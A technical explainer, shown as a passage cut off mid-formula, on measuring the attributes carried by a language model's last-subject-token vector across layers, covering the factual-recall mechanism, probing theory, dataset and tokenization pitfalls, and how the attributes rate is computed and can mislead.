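# Measuring which attributes a language model's subject representation carries, layer by layer

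## What a subject representation is and what measuring it can show

In research on how language models recall facts, a subject representation is the vector (a long list of numbers) at the last token of a subject's name after a given layer. The subject is what a factual prompt is about, such as a person, city or company. When a model processes the name of Mark Messier, a Canadian ice-hockey player, the vector at the end of the name comes to carry properties that are not in the prompt, such as his sport and league. These properties are the subject's attributes. A relation, such as "plays the sport of" or "was born in", is the kind of fact a prompt is meant to elicit, and it links the subject to an answer.

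Some people measure these vectors to learn where in the network a stored fact surfaces, so that they can edit it. Others want to find outputs that contradict information the model had available. The numbers in a vector are unlabeled, so every measurement needs a method for turning them into words or categories, and the choice of method limits what the measurement can show.

### Tokens, layers and the running vector

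A GPT-type language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models on which much of this research is based, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. They split the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". For each token, the model looks up a starting vector in an embedding matrix, and each layer in a stack then changes that vector in turn. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which appear in more recent work, have 32 and 36.

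Each position in the text keeps its own vector from bottom to top, and each layer adds to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at one position, leaving out bias terms and normalisation, as

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the contribution of the attention sublayer, and m(ℓ) is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Attention consists of many heads working side by side. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result. Information moves from one position to another only through attention. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by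 one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix:

m(ℓ) = W₂ σ(W₁(a(ℓ) + x(ℓ−1)))

Many researchers regard these two matrices as a store of facts, in which the first detects a pattern and the second adds associated content to the vector. GPT-J runs attention and MLP in parallel, so its MLP receives x(ℓ−1) without a(ℓ). Anyone adapting code from one model to another has to check whether the MLP's input includes a(ℓ).

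After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Only the vector at the last position of the prompt directly affects the next word. But vectors at every position and layer have the same length, so a researcher can multiply any of them by the output matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens.

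For "Mark Messier" in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues got a list at layer 25 that begins "Jr", "Sr", "era". By layer 35 the list includes "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers", but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", two clubs for which Messier never played. The list contains words associated with the subject, and some of them would make false statements about him. The projection is also approximate, and less accurate in early layers, so an uninformative list at layer 5 is poor evidence that the vector lacks the information.

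### Why the last token of the name

In these models a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. At "Piet" the model has no access to the rest of the name. The last-subject position, "nea", is the first where one vector can combine all four pieces. Experiments support using this position. In GPT-2, cutting the final position's access to it typically lowered the probability of the right answer by 50 to 100 percent. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already found strong causal effects there in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

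The one-way rule also means that the vector can depend only on the name and the text before it. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the vector at the end of "Merkel" cannot reflect the relation being asked about, because the relation comes afterwards. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first and may affect the vector. Other earlier context may affect it too. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined prompts that specify a year, in four open-weight models. The year shifted the last-subject vector towards the facts of that time, and a second route carried the year directly to the final position. A subject representation therefore belongs to a name in a particular prompt, and two measurements of the same name can differ just because the prompts differ.

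*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the causal effect at the token just after the subject grew in every model when tests were restricted to one-token subjects. The suggested explanation is that a single token leaves too little room for information to accumulate, so some of it accumulates at the next position. A measurement on "France" could therefore miss information that it would capture for a longer name such as "Pietro Mennea".

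### How a model recalls a fact, in outline

The usual account comes from Geva and colleagues, who traced correct answers through GPT-2 and GPT-J and described three steps. First, in a process called enrichment, MLP sublayers in the early layers add attribute information to the vector at the last-subject position. Information about the relation then moves to the final position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers combine the two by extracting the requested attribute from the subject representation and writing it at the final position. With "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" gains many attributes of the company, information about "owned by" moves to the final position, and attention heads extract "Apple". Geva and colleagues observed this last step for 68.2 percent of the queries in GPT-2, so the account describes the main route but not necessarily the only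 one.

Later work supports the same sequence but complicates the account of enrichment. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirmed the order in four newer models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, where the relation began to control the final position 10 to 16 layers before the specific subject did. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject before the model could give the right answer. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80 percent of facts, a different, deeper set of layers also worked when the experimenters forced the computation through it, though nobody knows whether the model ever uses that set without intervention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts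 the Same Way?* traced the early effect mainly to attention in Qwen-based models, whereas GPT-2 relies on MLPs. The important finding for measurements at the last-subject position is that attributes build up there before the answer forms at the end of the prompt. This finding has held up better than the claim that early MLPs cause the buildup.

### Predictable, readable, used

Suppose a measurement finds "London" in the vector at the word "England". This could support three different claims:

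- **Predictable:** someone who has the vector can work out the attribute from it.
- **Readable:** the attribute is in a form that the model's later layers can pick up from the vector as it stands.
- **Used:** the model's answer to this prompt depends on it.

An attribute can be predictable from a subject's vector before the model has done any processing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that the vectors of BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides, hold no more information about a linguistic property than the sentence itself. The model computes its vectors from the text by a fixed procedure, and processing can lose information but cannot add any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where I is mutual information, T the property, R the vector and S the sentence. The same reasoning applies to facts about subjects.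 The word "England" is enough to look up the capital, and so is the embedding of "England" before the first layer has run. A probe (a small classifier trained on such vectors) that had memorised one entry per country would predict London at layer 0.

What the layers contribute is accessibility. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the point with intercepted messages: an encrypted message contains the enemy's plans in full, but they are of no use until someone decrypts it. The paper replaces ordinary information with a quantity that depends on the reader:

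I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

V is the set of functions the reader can compute, A is the attribute, and H_V is the lowest prediction error, measured as entropy, that any function in V can reach. The difference is how much seeing the vector helps such a reader predict A. Computation can raise this quantity but can never raise I.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) concluded from this, in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, that a probe meant to measure what a component could extract should have the same form as that component. The amount it measures is an upper limit on what the component does extract. They trained a probe with the form of an attention head on BERT's vectors, and it recovered 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's syntax tree. However, none of BERT's own trained heads computed weights that closely resembled such trees.

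An attribute can be predictable from a subject's embedding but hardly readable by the upper layers, as London is for England. The whole model starts from that embedding and does get to London, so a claim that an attribute is readable should specify which part of the model reads it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, fitted linear maps that approximate how GPT-J gets from a subject to its answer. Maps applied to the embedding reproduced the model's answers much less often than maps applied after some layers of enrichment. In a related test on GPT-2, Geva and colleagues fed subject vectors from early layers directly to later attention sublayers, which then produced the answer up to 50 percent less often.

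After enrichment, London can be read from the subject representation, but the model may still not use it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence a third time. The model almost always continued with the falsehood. Over 11,891 such prompts, it ranked the true answer first in only 2 percent of cases. A map fitted for the relation and applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first in 54 percent of cases and in the top three in 71 percent.

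An ordinary prompt is harder to judge than this one, where the wrong output is revealing. If the vector yields London and the model also answers London, the agreement proves very little, because the model may have reached the answer some other way. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model can complete with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. They judged that 510 of the 1,209 prompts in a standard test set for GPT-2 probably allow shortcuts such as guessing from the name.

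To establish that a model uses a property, one has to intervene by changing the vector during a run and checking whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this for grammatical properties in BERT, deleting the directions in the vector from which linear probes could recover a property. Deleting broad part-of-speech information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while deleting equally many random directions cut it only to 89.7. A probe also detected phrase beginnings with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 for always guessing the more common class, yet deleting that information left word prediction at 94.2 percent, compared with 94.0 before. The information was easy to extract but made no difference to word prediction at that stage of the network, though *Amnesic Probing* suggests that an earlier stage may have used it.

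A model can also stop using the vector at the subject partway through the network. When Agarwal replaced this vector with another subject's, the answer switched in 90 to 100 percent of cases in early and middle layers but in only 2 to 4 percent in late ones. By the late layers, the information had moved to the final position. An accurate late-layer measurement at the subject may therefore have no bearing on the answer.

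Some philosophers would not call a vector a "representation" unless the model uses its content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, one of which is that the system uses the information for the task. The term "subject representation" is looser, because it refers to a place in the network and leaves open whether the model uses anything found there.

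A failed reading needs the same caution. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6 percent of its answers for that relation. A linear map at a single layer does not capture how the model produces those answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar mismatch in image models. Swapping certain middle-layer vectors changed the model's count of objects, although probes recovered little about the count from those vectors.

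### What the four families of method report

Word-overlap methods measure the attributes rate, which is the share of a vector's top-ranked words that appear on a list of words related to the subject. This is only loose evidence of readability, because the ranking comes from the output matrix and not from the attention heads that draw on this position. Lenses, which are fixed maps from a vector to a ranking of the vocabulary, show how high a particular word such as "hockey" ranks, so they bear on readability for one attribute at a time. Probes measure how well a small trained model predicts a named attribute for subjects it has not seen. This is evidence that the attribute is predictable, but it is evidence of readability only to the extent that the probe resembles something in the model. Fitted linear maps measure how often an approximation of the model's own computation gives the model's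 own answer, which makes them the most direct of the four on readability. Showing that the model uses an attribute also requires an intervention, for which a probe or a fitted map can supply the direction in which to change the vector.

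## Choosing subjects, prompts and answer tokens

Every method for reading a subject representation needs a list of subjects, a text containing each name, and an answer to compare the reading with. Mistakes in these choices can change a result as much as the choice of method, and some produce scores that look unusually good.

### The usual datasets

Researchers often take their subjects from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test whether an edit to a model's stored facts worked. It has 21,919 records, with 20,391 subjects and 749 distinct answers. Each record starts from a fact in the public database Wikidata, which a handwritten template turns into a prompt. The template "{} plays the sport of", for example, becomes "LeBron James plays the sport of". One record gives Pierre Curie's field of work, with physics as the true answer and medicine as a false answer for the editing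 test. Each record also has two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about other subjects with the same true answer. A measurement needs only the subject, the prompt and the true answer, though the rewordings help to check whether the model's answer is stable.

The other common source is the LRE dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, named after the linear relational embeddings they fitted. It has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject-answer pairs. The 26 factual relations account for 9,696 of these pairs, and the rest cover common sense, word forms and social biases.

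| Relation | Example | Pairs | Distinct answers | GPT-J correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | Roger Federer → tennis | 318 | 5 | 244 |
| product made by company | Siri → Apple | 522 | 30 | 366 |
| lead singer of band | Chris Martin → Coldplay | 21 | 21 | 13 |
| outside color of fruit | banana → yellow | 30 | 9 | 12 |
| past tense of verb | close → closed | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| gender linked to occupation | doctor → man | 19 | 2 | 10 |

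The last column is an average over 24 trials and excludes the eight pairs used as examples in the prompt, so GPT-J got nearly every lead singer it was tested on right. The relations range in size from 19 pairs for presidents to 994 for people and their mothers, but a plain average over relations gives each the same weight. Hernandez and colleagues took 20 of the 26 factual relations from CounterFact, so the two datasets are not fully independent tests of a result.

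### Filtering to facts the model answers correctly

Most studies discard the prompts that a model gets wrong, on the grounds that there is no stored fact to look for. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue each CounterFact prompt, kept the texts in which the right answer came before any other capitalized word, and cut each text just before the answer. In a random sample of 1,000 such prompts, the model gave the right token an average probability of only 27 percent, so a fact can count as "known" even when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

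Letting the model write part of the prompt also caused errors. Among the 1,209 known facts for GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues found eight prompts containing the word "not". One is "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and "French" counts as correct. Other prompts end in phrases that reveal the answer, such as "the sport of ice" or "the field of quantum".

A prompt filter made for one model does not carry over to another, and sometimes fails on the model it was made for. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) rechecked two published sets of 10,000 CounterFact prompts, one made for Pythia 6.9B and one for GPT-2 small. The true answer ranked first for 9,137 prompts with Pythia but only 5,179 with GPT-2. Accuracy also depends on the examples placed in the prompt. In trials by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J named the correct playing position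 for an average of 243 athletes, with a standard deviation of 94 depending on which examples preceded the question.

Filtering out the subjects a model gets wrong limits what a study can conclude. GPT-J names the mother correctly for about 183 of the 994 people in the LRE dataset, and LLaMA-13B for about 614. A filtered result for GPT-J therefore describes fewer than a fifth of these people, probably the better-known ones, and comparing it with a filtered result for LLaMA-13B would compare different groups. Using only people whom both models get right makes the groups the same but leaves even fewer people. Filtering also removes every case in which the vector contains the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, and studies of contradictions between a model's output and its internal information need those cases. The alternative is to keep all subjects and compare the reading with the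 model's answer. The score then measures agreement with the model, including its errors and guesses.

The filter also lets through answers reached by shortcuts, such as guessing a birthplace from a name. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 facts as possible shortcuts. The wording of the prompt was enough to suggest the answer in 335 of them, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. Another check, based on Wikipedia page views, marked about 365 subjects as too obscure for the model to have memorized the fact. Only about 478 facts passed both checks.

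This matters because the shortcuts leave a different trace inside the model. Saynova and colleagues disrupted the subject's name and then restored internal vectors to see which ones brought the answer back. For facts that GPT-2 XL had probably memorized, the effect peaked at the middle-layer MLP outputs at the last-subject position. Guesses and shortcut answers showed no such peak. A sample with about a third each of memorized facts, guesses and shortcut answers still showed the peak, even though two thirds of its prompts were of kinds that showed none when analyzed separately.

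Their stricter filter requires the same answer among the top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt. It also replaces the subject with "He" or "It" to check whether the prompt alone suggests the answer, and prompts the model for the country or city where the name is common. Only 191 facts for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B passed, and some shortcuts still get through. For example, none of the shortcut filters caught GPT-2 XL linking the invented person Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy.

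### Answers that share a first token

A model produces one token at a time, so most studies check only the first token of the answer. Geva and colleagues, for example, accept "Wash" for Washington. This works as long as no other answer in the relation begins with the same token. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) counts how many distinct answers in each relation of the LRE dataset share a first token with another answer. The share exceeds 25 percent in six of the 47 relations. It reaches 61 percent for mothers, 58 percent for fathers and 45 percent for universities, where 29 of the 69 names begin with "University".

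Rohweder and colleagues' main model, OLMo 3 7B, answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation. They report a faithfulness of 0.59 for this relation, which means that a fitted linear map reproduced the model's top answer for 59 percent of the people. A method that ignored the person and always returned "University" would score the same, so the result is no evidence that the map recovers where anyone studied.

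First-token scoring can also reject a right answer. In an experiment on capitals and largest cities, "Delhi" counted as a miss because the expected answer was "New Delhi", and "Sao" did not match "São". "N" alone counted as a hit for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. Comparing complete answers avoids these errors, but many methods of reading a vector yield only one token. For those methods, the simplest fix is to leave out relations in which many answers share a first token. Enough relations remain, since Hernandez and colleagues found 26 in which every answer has its own first token for all three of their models.

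Numeric answers need a separate check because their first token may be only a space. Rohweder and colleagues at first got a faithfulness of 1.000 for two relations, the birth years and election years of US presidents. The OLMo tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so both the model and the fitted map were predicting only the space. When they moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Even then, the first token, "174", identifies only the decade.

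The false scores would also have distorted the study's main result. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.74 with a score from the entity lens, a readout of the subject's vector that uses no information about the relation. With the two perfect scores included, the correlation would have been 0.42. LLaMA's tokenizer is worse because it splits years into single digits, so the first token of every presidential birth year is "1", and Hernandez and colleagues left out both year relations for that model.

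### Names that the model takes for someone else

The LRE dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but when Rohweder and colleagues applied the entity lens to his name, the top token was "whistlebl". They concluded that the model had linked the surname to Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also an abbreviation used for computer-controlled machine tools.

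These diagnoses rest on reading the top words, and nobody has tested them by intervention, but they are plausible. They matter for scoring because, if the vector represents a law firm, failing to find "actor" in it is not evidence about how well the method reads occupations. A researcher can catch many such cases by letting the model complete "Barry Sobel is known for" and checking whether the description fits the actor. Writing "the actor Barry Sobel" would remove the ambiguity, but it would also put the occupation into the prompt.

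For some names, the last token is a poor place to measure attributes even when the model represents the right entity. Meng and colleagues found that "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric" when GPT-2 XL predicted where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered, and that "Windows" was the decisive word in "Windows Media Player".

### The text before the name

A subject should not come first in the prompt. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), 151,830 of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3 8B's vocabulary produce extremely large values in the middle layers when they come first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt and pushes its vector towards one direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that after one early layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every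 input. If "France" and "Spain" each open a prompt as a single token, their subject representations will look nearly alike. Longer names are less affected, because their last token is not in first position. Relations about countries can therefore look different from relations about people just because the names differ in length.

Rohweder and colleagues noticed unusually large subject vectors in Qwen3 8B and put a newline at the start of the prompt, which moves every subject out of first position. They then compared eight neutral prompts, which do not ask for any particular fact. They recalculated the correlation between the entity lens and faithfulness for each prompt, keeping the layer, subjects and faithfulness scores the same.

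| Neutral prompt | Text before the name | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| {name} is | none | 0.236 |
| {name} | none | 0.248 |
| {name} is known for | none | 0.343 |
| {name} can be described as | none | 0.430 |
| (newline) {name} is known for | newline | 0.665 |
| Facts about {name}: | words | 0.673 |
| Information about {name}: | words | 0.700 |
| Entity: {name} is known for | words | 0.733 |

All four prompts that begin with the name do worse than any of the four that do not. Adding only a newline before the name raises the correlation from 0.343 to 0.665, so most of the gap comes from position. The wording after the name also has some effect on the entity lens, which Rohweder and colleagues compute from the whole prompt, but it does not change the subject's vector.

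The differences among the last four prompts are small for a correlation over 26 relations. Rohweder and colleagues tried the alternatives only after the original prompt gave a low result. Reporting the best result from such a search will overstate the finding, but they compared models using the newline version, which was not the best. Hernandez and colleagues found that wording had little effect when example facts came before the subject. Faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four ways of asking GPT-J for a capital.

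Some tokenizers add a start marker to every text, which has the same effect as the newline, so it is worth checking which tokens the model receives. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also found that periods and newlines can behave like first tokens. A name that ends in a period, such as "Apple Inc.", might therefore have an unusually long vector at its last token. Comparing the lengths of the subject vectors before any other analysis would reveal this.

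### Splitting the data by entity

Probes and fitted maps learn from some subjects and have to work on others. Both datasets have one row per fact, so a random split of the rows can put the same person in both the training set and the test set. The father and mother relations in the LRE dataset, for example, share 748 subjects. A probe trained on both relations could then do well on a test row partly because it had memorized that person's vector. Training on CounterFact and testing on the LRE dataset has the same weakness, since one supplied much of the other. A safe split takes five steps:

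1. Give each subject one identifier, such as its Wikidata entry, and merge different spellings of its name.
2. Shuffle the identifiers and assign each to a training, validation or test set.
3. Put every fact and every reworded prompt about a subject in that subject's set.
4. Take the example facts that appear in prompts from the training subjects.
5. Choose the layer and other settings on the validation set, then score the test set once.

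Rohweder and colleagues did not do all of this, as they acknowledge. For each relation, they tried 36 combinations of layer and scaling factor and kept the one that did best on the same subjects they used for the reported score. Those subjects included the eight that appeared as examples in the prompt and the eight used to fit the map. Including these 16 makes little difference among 994 people, but for capitals they are 16 of 24 countries. Excluding them would have left eight countries, each of which would move the score by 12.5 percentage points. Relations with so few subjects need repeated random splits, such as the 24 that Hernandez and colleagues averaged over.

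### When many subjects share one answer

Splitting by entity keeps subjects apart, but the same answers still appear in both sets. The 947 landmarks in the LRE dataset lie on five continents, so a method can score well by learning five broad groups or by favoring the most common continent. Neither strategy works for chief executives, because nearly every company has a different one. Rohweder and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.92 for continents and 0.05 for chief executives.

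They also showed that a fitted map can give some correct answers without using the subject. When they removed the part of the map that depends on the subject, the remaining constant gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right position for 7, but the right capital for none of 22 countries.

The number of subjects per answer is only part of the explanation. Each country has its own capital, yet that relation reached 0.88, and across the 28 relations the correlation between subjects per answer and faithfulness was a weak 0.36. Still, a raw score is hard to interpret without the score that a constant answer would get:

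baseline = (number of subjects with the most common answer) / (number of subjects)

The answers to count are the ones used for scoring, which for faithfulness are the model's own first tokens. The gender of first names has two possible answers, so the baseline is at least about 0.5 and the reported faithfulness of 0.53 is unimpressive. The score of 0.40 for the currencies of 30 countries is probably the stronger result, because there are 23 different answers.

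### Checklist

- Rerun the known-fact filter on the model under study, and report how many subjects it removes.
- Test whether the prompt or the name alone is enough to produce the answer.
- Print the tokens of every answer, and look for shared first tokens, bare spaces and split numbers.
- Have the model describe each subject, and mark those it takes for someone else.
- Put the same neutral text before every name, and compare the lengths of the subject vectors.
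- Fix the prompt before looking at results, or report every prompt tried.
- Split by entity, and choose settings on subjects that do not count towards the final score.
- Report the constant-answer baseline next to every score.

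## Computing the attributes rate

The attributes rate estimates how much of a vector's readable content has to do with the subject, without requiring anyone to choose an attribute in advance. A researcher converts the vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, takes the top 50, and counts how many belong to a bank of tokens from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Geva and colleagues introduced the measure because human raters often disagree about how closely two words relate, especially when the words are different parts of speech. If T is the set of top-ranked tokens and A(s) is the bank for subject s, the rate is

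AR(T, A(s)) = |T ∩ A(s)| / |T|

With 50 tokens, each match adds two percentage points.

### Building the bank and counting matches

The original procedure has seven steps:

1. Search English Wikipedia for the subject's name and retrieve 100 paragraphs with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to the rarer words in a query.
2. Keep the paragraphs in which the exact name appears, either in the text or in the title of the page or section. A search for "2020 Summer Olympics" also returns paragraphs about the 2004 Games, and this step removes them.
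3. Cut the paragraphs into tokens with the tokenizer of the model under study, and keep one copy of each token.
4. Delete stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") with the list in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. Delete tokens of fewer than three characters, not counting spaces. The remaining tokens are the bank.
5. Run the prompt and save the vector at the last-subject position after each layer.
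6. Multiply each vector by the output matrix and sort the vocabulary by score.
7. Divide the number of top-50 tokens that are in the bank by 50, and average over subjects.

For the GPT-2 subjects, an average of 58.1 paragraphs remained after the second step, and the finished banks contained 1,154 tokens on average. For GPT-J, the averages were 54.3 paragraphs and 1,073 tokens.

As a side effect, the exact-name rule discards paragraphs that refer only to "Messier" unless a title gives the full name, and it keeps paragraphs about namesakes. For example, one subject is the English footballer Mark Walters, and his bank would also include words about any other Mark Walters on Wikipedia.

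Removing stopwords and short tokens from the model's ranking can change the score even when the vector stays the same. The bank cannot contain such tokens, so each one in the top 50 counts as a miss. Geva and colleagues describe the top 50 only as the tokens with the highest probabilities. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, reimplemented the measure and removed stopwords and short tokens from the ranking before taking the top 50. For example, if an unfiltered top 50 contains 20 matches and 10 stopwords or short tokens, the rate is 40 percent. Filtering replaces those 10 with the next 10 eligible tokens, and if four of them match, the rate rises to 48 percent.

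Two published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same filter. Anyone reproducing the 2023 numbers should take the filtering rule from the notebook that Geva and colleagues released, which contains the evaluation for GPT-2 XL. The code runs unchanged on other sizes of GPT-2. Other models need their own filtered prompts and new module names. For example, the first MLP matrix is "c_fc" in GPT-2 and "fc_in" in GPT-J.

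The choice of matrix also affects the measured rate. Sharma and colleagues write the projection with the input embedding matrix, which in GPT-2 is also the output matrix. Llama 2 has separate input and output matrices, and only the output matrix turns vectors into token scores. They also point out that the original implementation takes the final layer's vector after the model's last normalization step. If the vectors from earlier layers skip that step, a jump at the end of the curve may come from this difference. The simplest precaution is to apply the same normalization at every layer or leave the final layer off the plot.

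### A worked example

Geva and colleagues published some of the top-scoring words for "Mark Messier" at three layers of GPT-2, leaving out stopwords and word fragments. The table sorts these words using an assumed bank of words that Wikipedia passages about Messier would probably contain.

| Layer | In the assumed bank | Not in it | Too short for any bank | Rate, all words | Rate, short words removed |
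|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | final, stars, Junior | era, Era, senior, Clarence, High, Architects | Jr, Sr, MP, JR | 3/13 = 23% | 3/9 = 33% |
| 35 | Hockey, hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Islanders, Leafs, Montreal, Oilers | none | Jr, Sr | 9/11 = 82% | 9/9 = 100% |
| 40 | NHL, Hockey, Canucks, retired, hockey, Toronto, Islanders, Leafs, jersey, Oilers | none | Jr, Sr | 10/12 = 83% | 10/10 = 100% |

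These percentages are higher than a real measurement would give, because the lists contain about a dozen selected words rather than the full top 50. Still, the large rise between layers 25 and 35 reflects a real change in the lists, from words that could follow almost any man's name to words about ice hockey.

The three matches at layer 25 are doubtful. "Junior" appears there alongside "Jr", "Sr" and "senior", so it is probably a name suffix. It matches only because a passage about a hockey player is likely to mention junior hockey. The count compares only spellings, so it includes matches where the vector encodes a different meaning of the word. Without these three matches, the rate at layer 25 would be zero.

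The rate barely changes between layers 35 and 40, but the published list loses "Rangers" and "Montreal" and gains "retired", "Toronto" and "jersey". Messier captained the Rangers, so the later list is arguably less accurate.

### The original results

Geva and colleagues applied the measure to 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. In both models, the average rate at the last-subject position rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, or about 25 of the top 50 tokens. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the first token of the name, the token after the name, and the end of the prompt.

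The comparison between positions is better evidence of enrichment than the rise in the rate across layers. Because projection is less accurate in early layers, a rising curve could mean that attributes are accumulating or that the projection is improving. Geva and colleagues doubt that better projection explains the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still rising in the last few layers, where projection works well. Comparing positions within one layer avoids most of the problem, since the projection should be about equally accurate at each position. The exception is the first token of a name that opens the prompt, because its vector may hardly depend on which word it is.

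Geva and colleagues also measured the rate before any layer had run. The average of a name's token embeddings gave 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. These figures understate the starting point, because averaging the embeddings of "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" blurs whatever each token carries. When they scored each token separately and took the best one for each subject, the averages were 19.3 and 28.6 percent. Picking the best of several tokens inflates the result somewhat, but GPT-J's 28.6 percent is more than half the rate the subject representation eventually reaches. Some of the attribute words are therefore available from a single token of the name.

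### Removing MLP and attention updates

To find out which part of the network supplies the attribute words, Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP updates m(ℓ) at the last-subject position in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. They repeated this with the window starting at different layers, then did the same for the attention updates a(ℓ).

Removing the early MLP updates cut the attributes rate by about 88 percent on average, which would take a rate of 45 percent down to about 5 percent. Removing attention updates cut it by less than 30 percent, which would leave more than 31 percent. GPT-J showed a similar pattern at layer 22, and so did GPT-2 at other layers.

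The attribute words in the upper layers therefore depend on the early MLPs, which may write those words directly or add something that later layers turn into "hockey" and "NHL". Geva and colleagues looked for direct writing by splitting each MLP update into its component vectors and projecting the strongest ones. For the hockey player Brett Hull, a component in layer 4 promotes "Hockey", "NHL" and "ESPN". For Mark Walters, a component in layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports. They found these examples by manual inspection and did not measure how common such components are.

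Setting ten layers of updates to zero also produces vectors unlike any the model normally processes, so part of the fall could reflect general damage. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on five models in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a study of how irrelevant text in a prompt lowers accuracy. When they cancelled the early MLP updates at the subject, the correct answer's score before the softmax fell by 3.10 to 5.46 points. It also fell when they replaced the updates with other activations, which makes damage from the zeros a less likely explanation. But they measured the answer's score, not the attributes rate. They also warn that such an edit removes the whole update, including content unrelated to the attribute bank.

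Applying the 88 percent figure to models that rely more on early attention, such as those based on Qwen, would require a new test.

### What a high rate can hide

A word counts as an attribute if it occurs in a passage about the subject, which is a much weaker condition than being true of the subject. GPT-J's list for the American football player Joe Montana includes "quarterback" and "NFL", but also "career", "National", "Award" and "retired". The last four would fit passages about thousands of athletes, but all six would count equally.

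False associations can also raise the rate. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's list at layer 40 includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" as well as "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A single passage about a state visit to Thailand would turn both errors into matches.

Tokens from the subject's own name also count toward the rate. Every paragraph kept after the second step has the name in its text or in a title, so the bank will nearly always contain the name's longer tokens. For "iPod Classic", GPT-2's top words at layers 35 and 40 include "iPod", which repeats part of the input. Such repetition probably accounts for some of the 19.3 percent at the embeddings, because multiplying a token's embedding by the embedding matrix tends to give high scores to the token itself and its close variants.

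One attribute can also be counted several times, because GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. "Hockey" and "hockey" both count at layer 35, and GPT-J's list for Messier at layer 17 contains "ice" twice. Merging these variants before counting would turn the rate into a share of distinct words, but it would no longer be comparable with the published figures.

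The correct answer to the prompt may rank low in a vector even when the vector's attributes rate is high. In cases where attention heads extracted the correct answer, its average rank in the subject representation was 999.5, far below the top 50. The rate measures general relatedness to the subject, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular attribute can be read from the vector.

### Chance and the size of the bank

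Some matches happen by chance. If someone picked tokens at random from a vocabulary V, the expected rate would be

chance = |A(s)| / |V|

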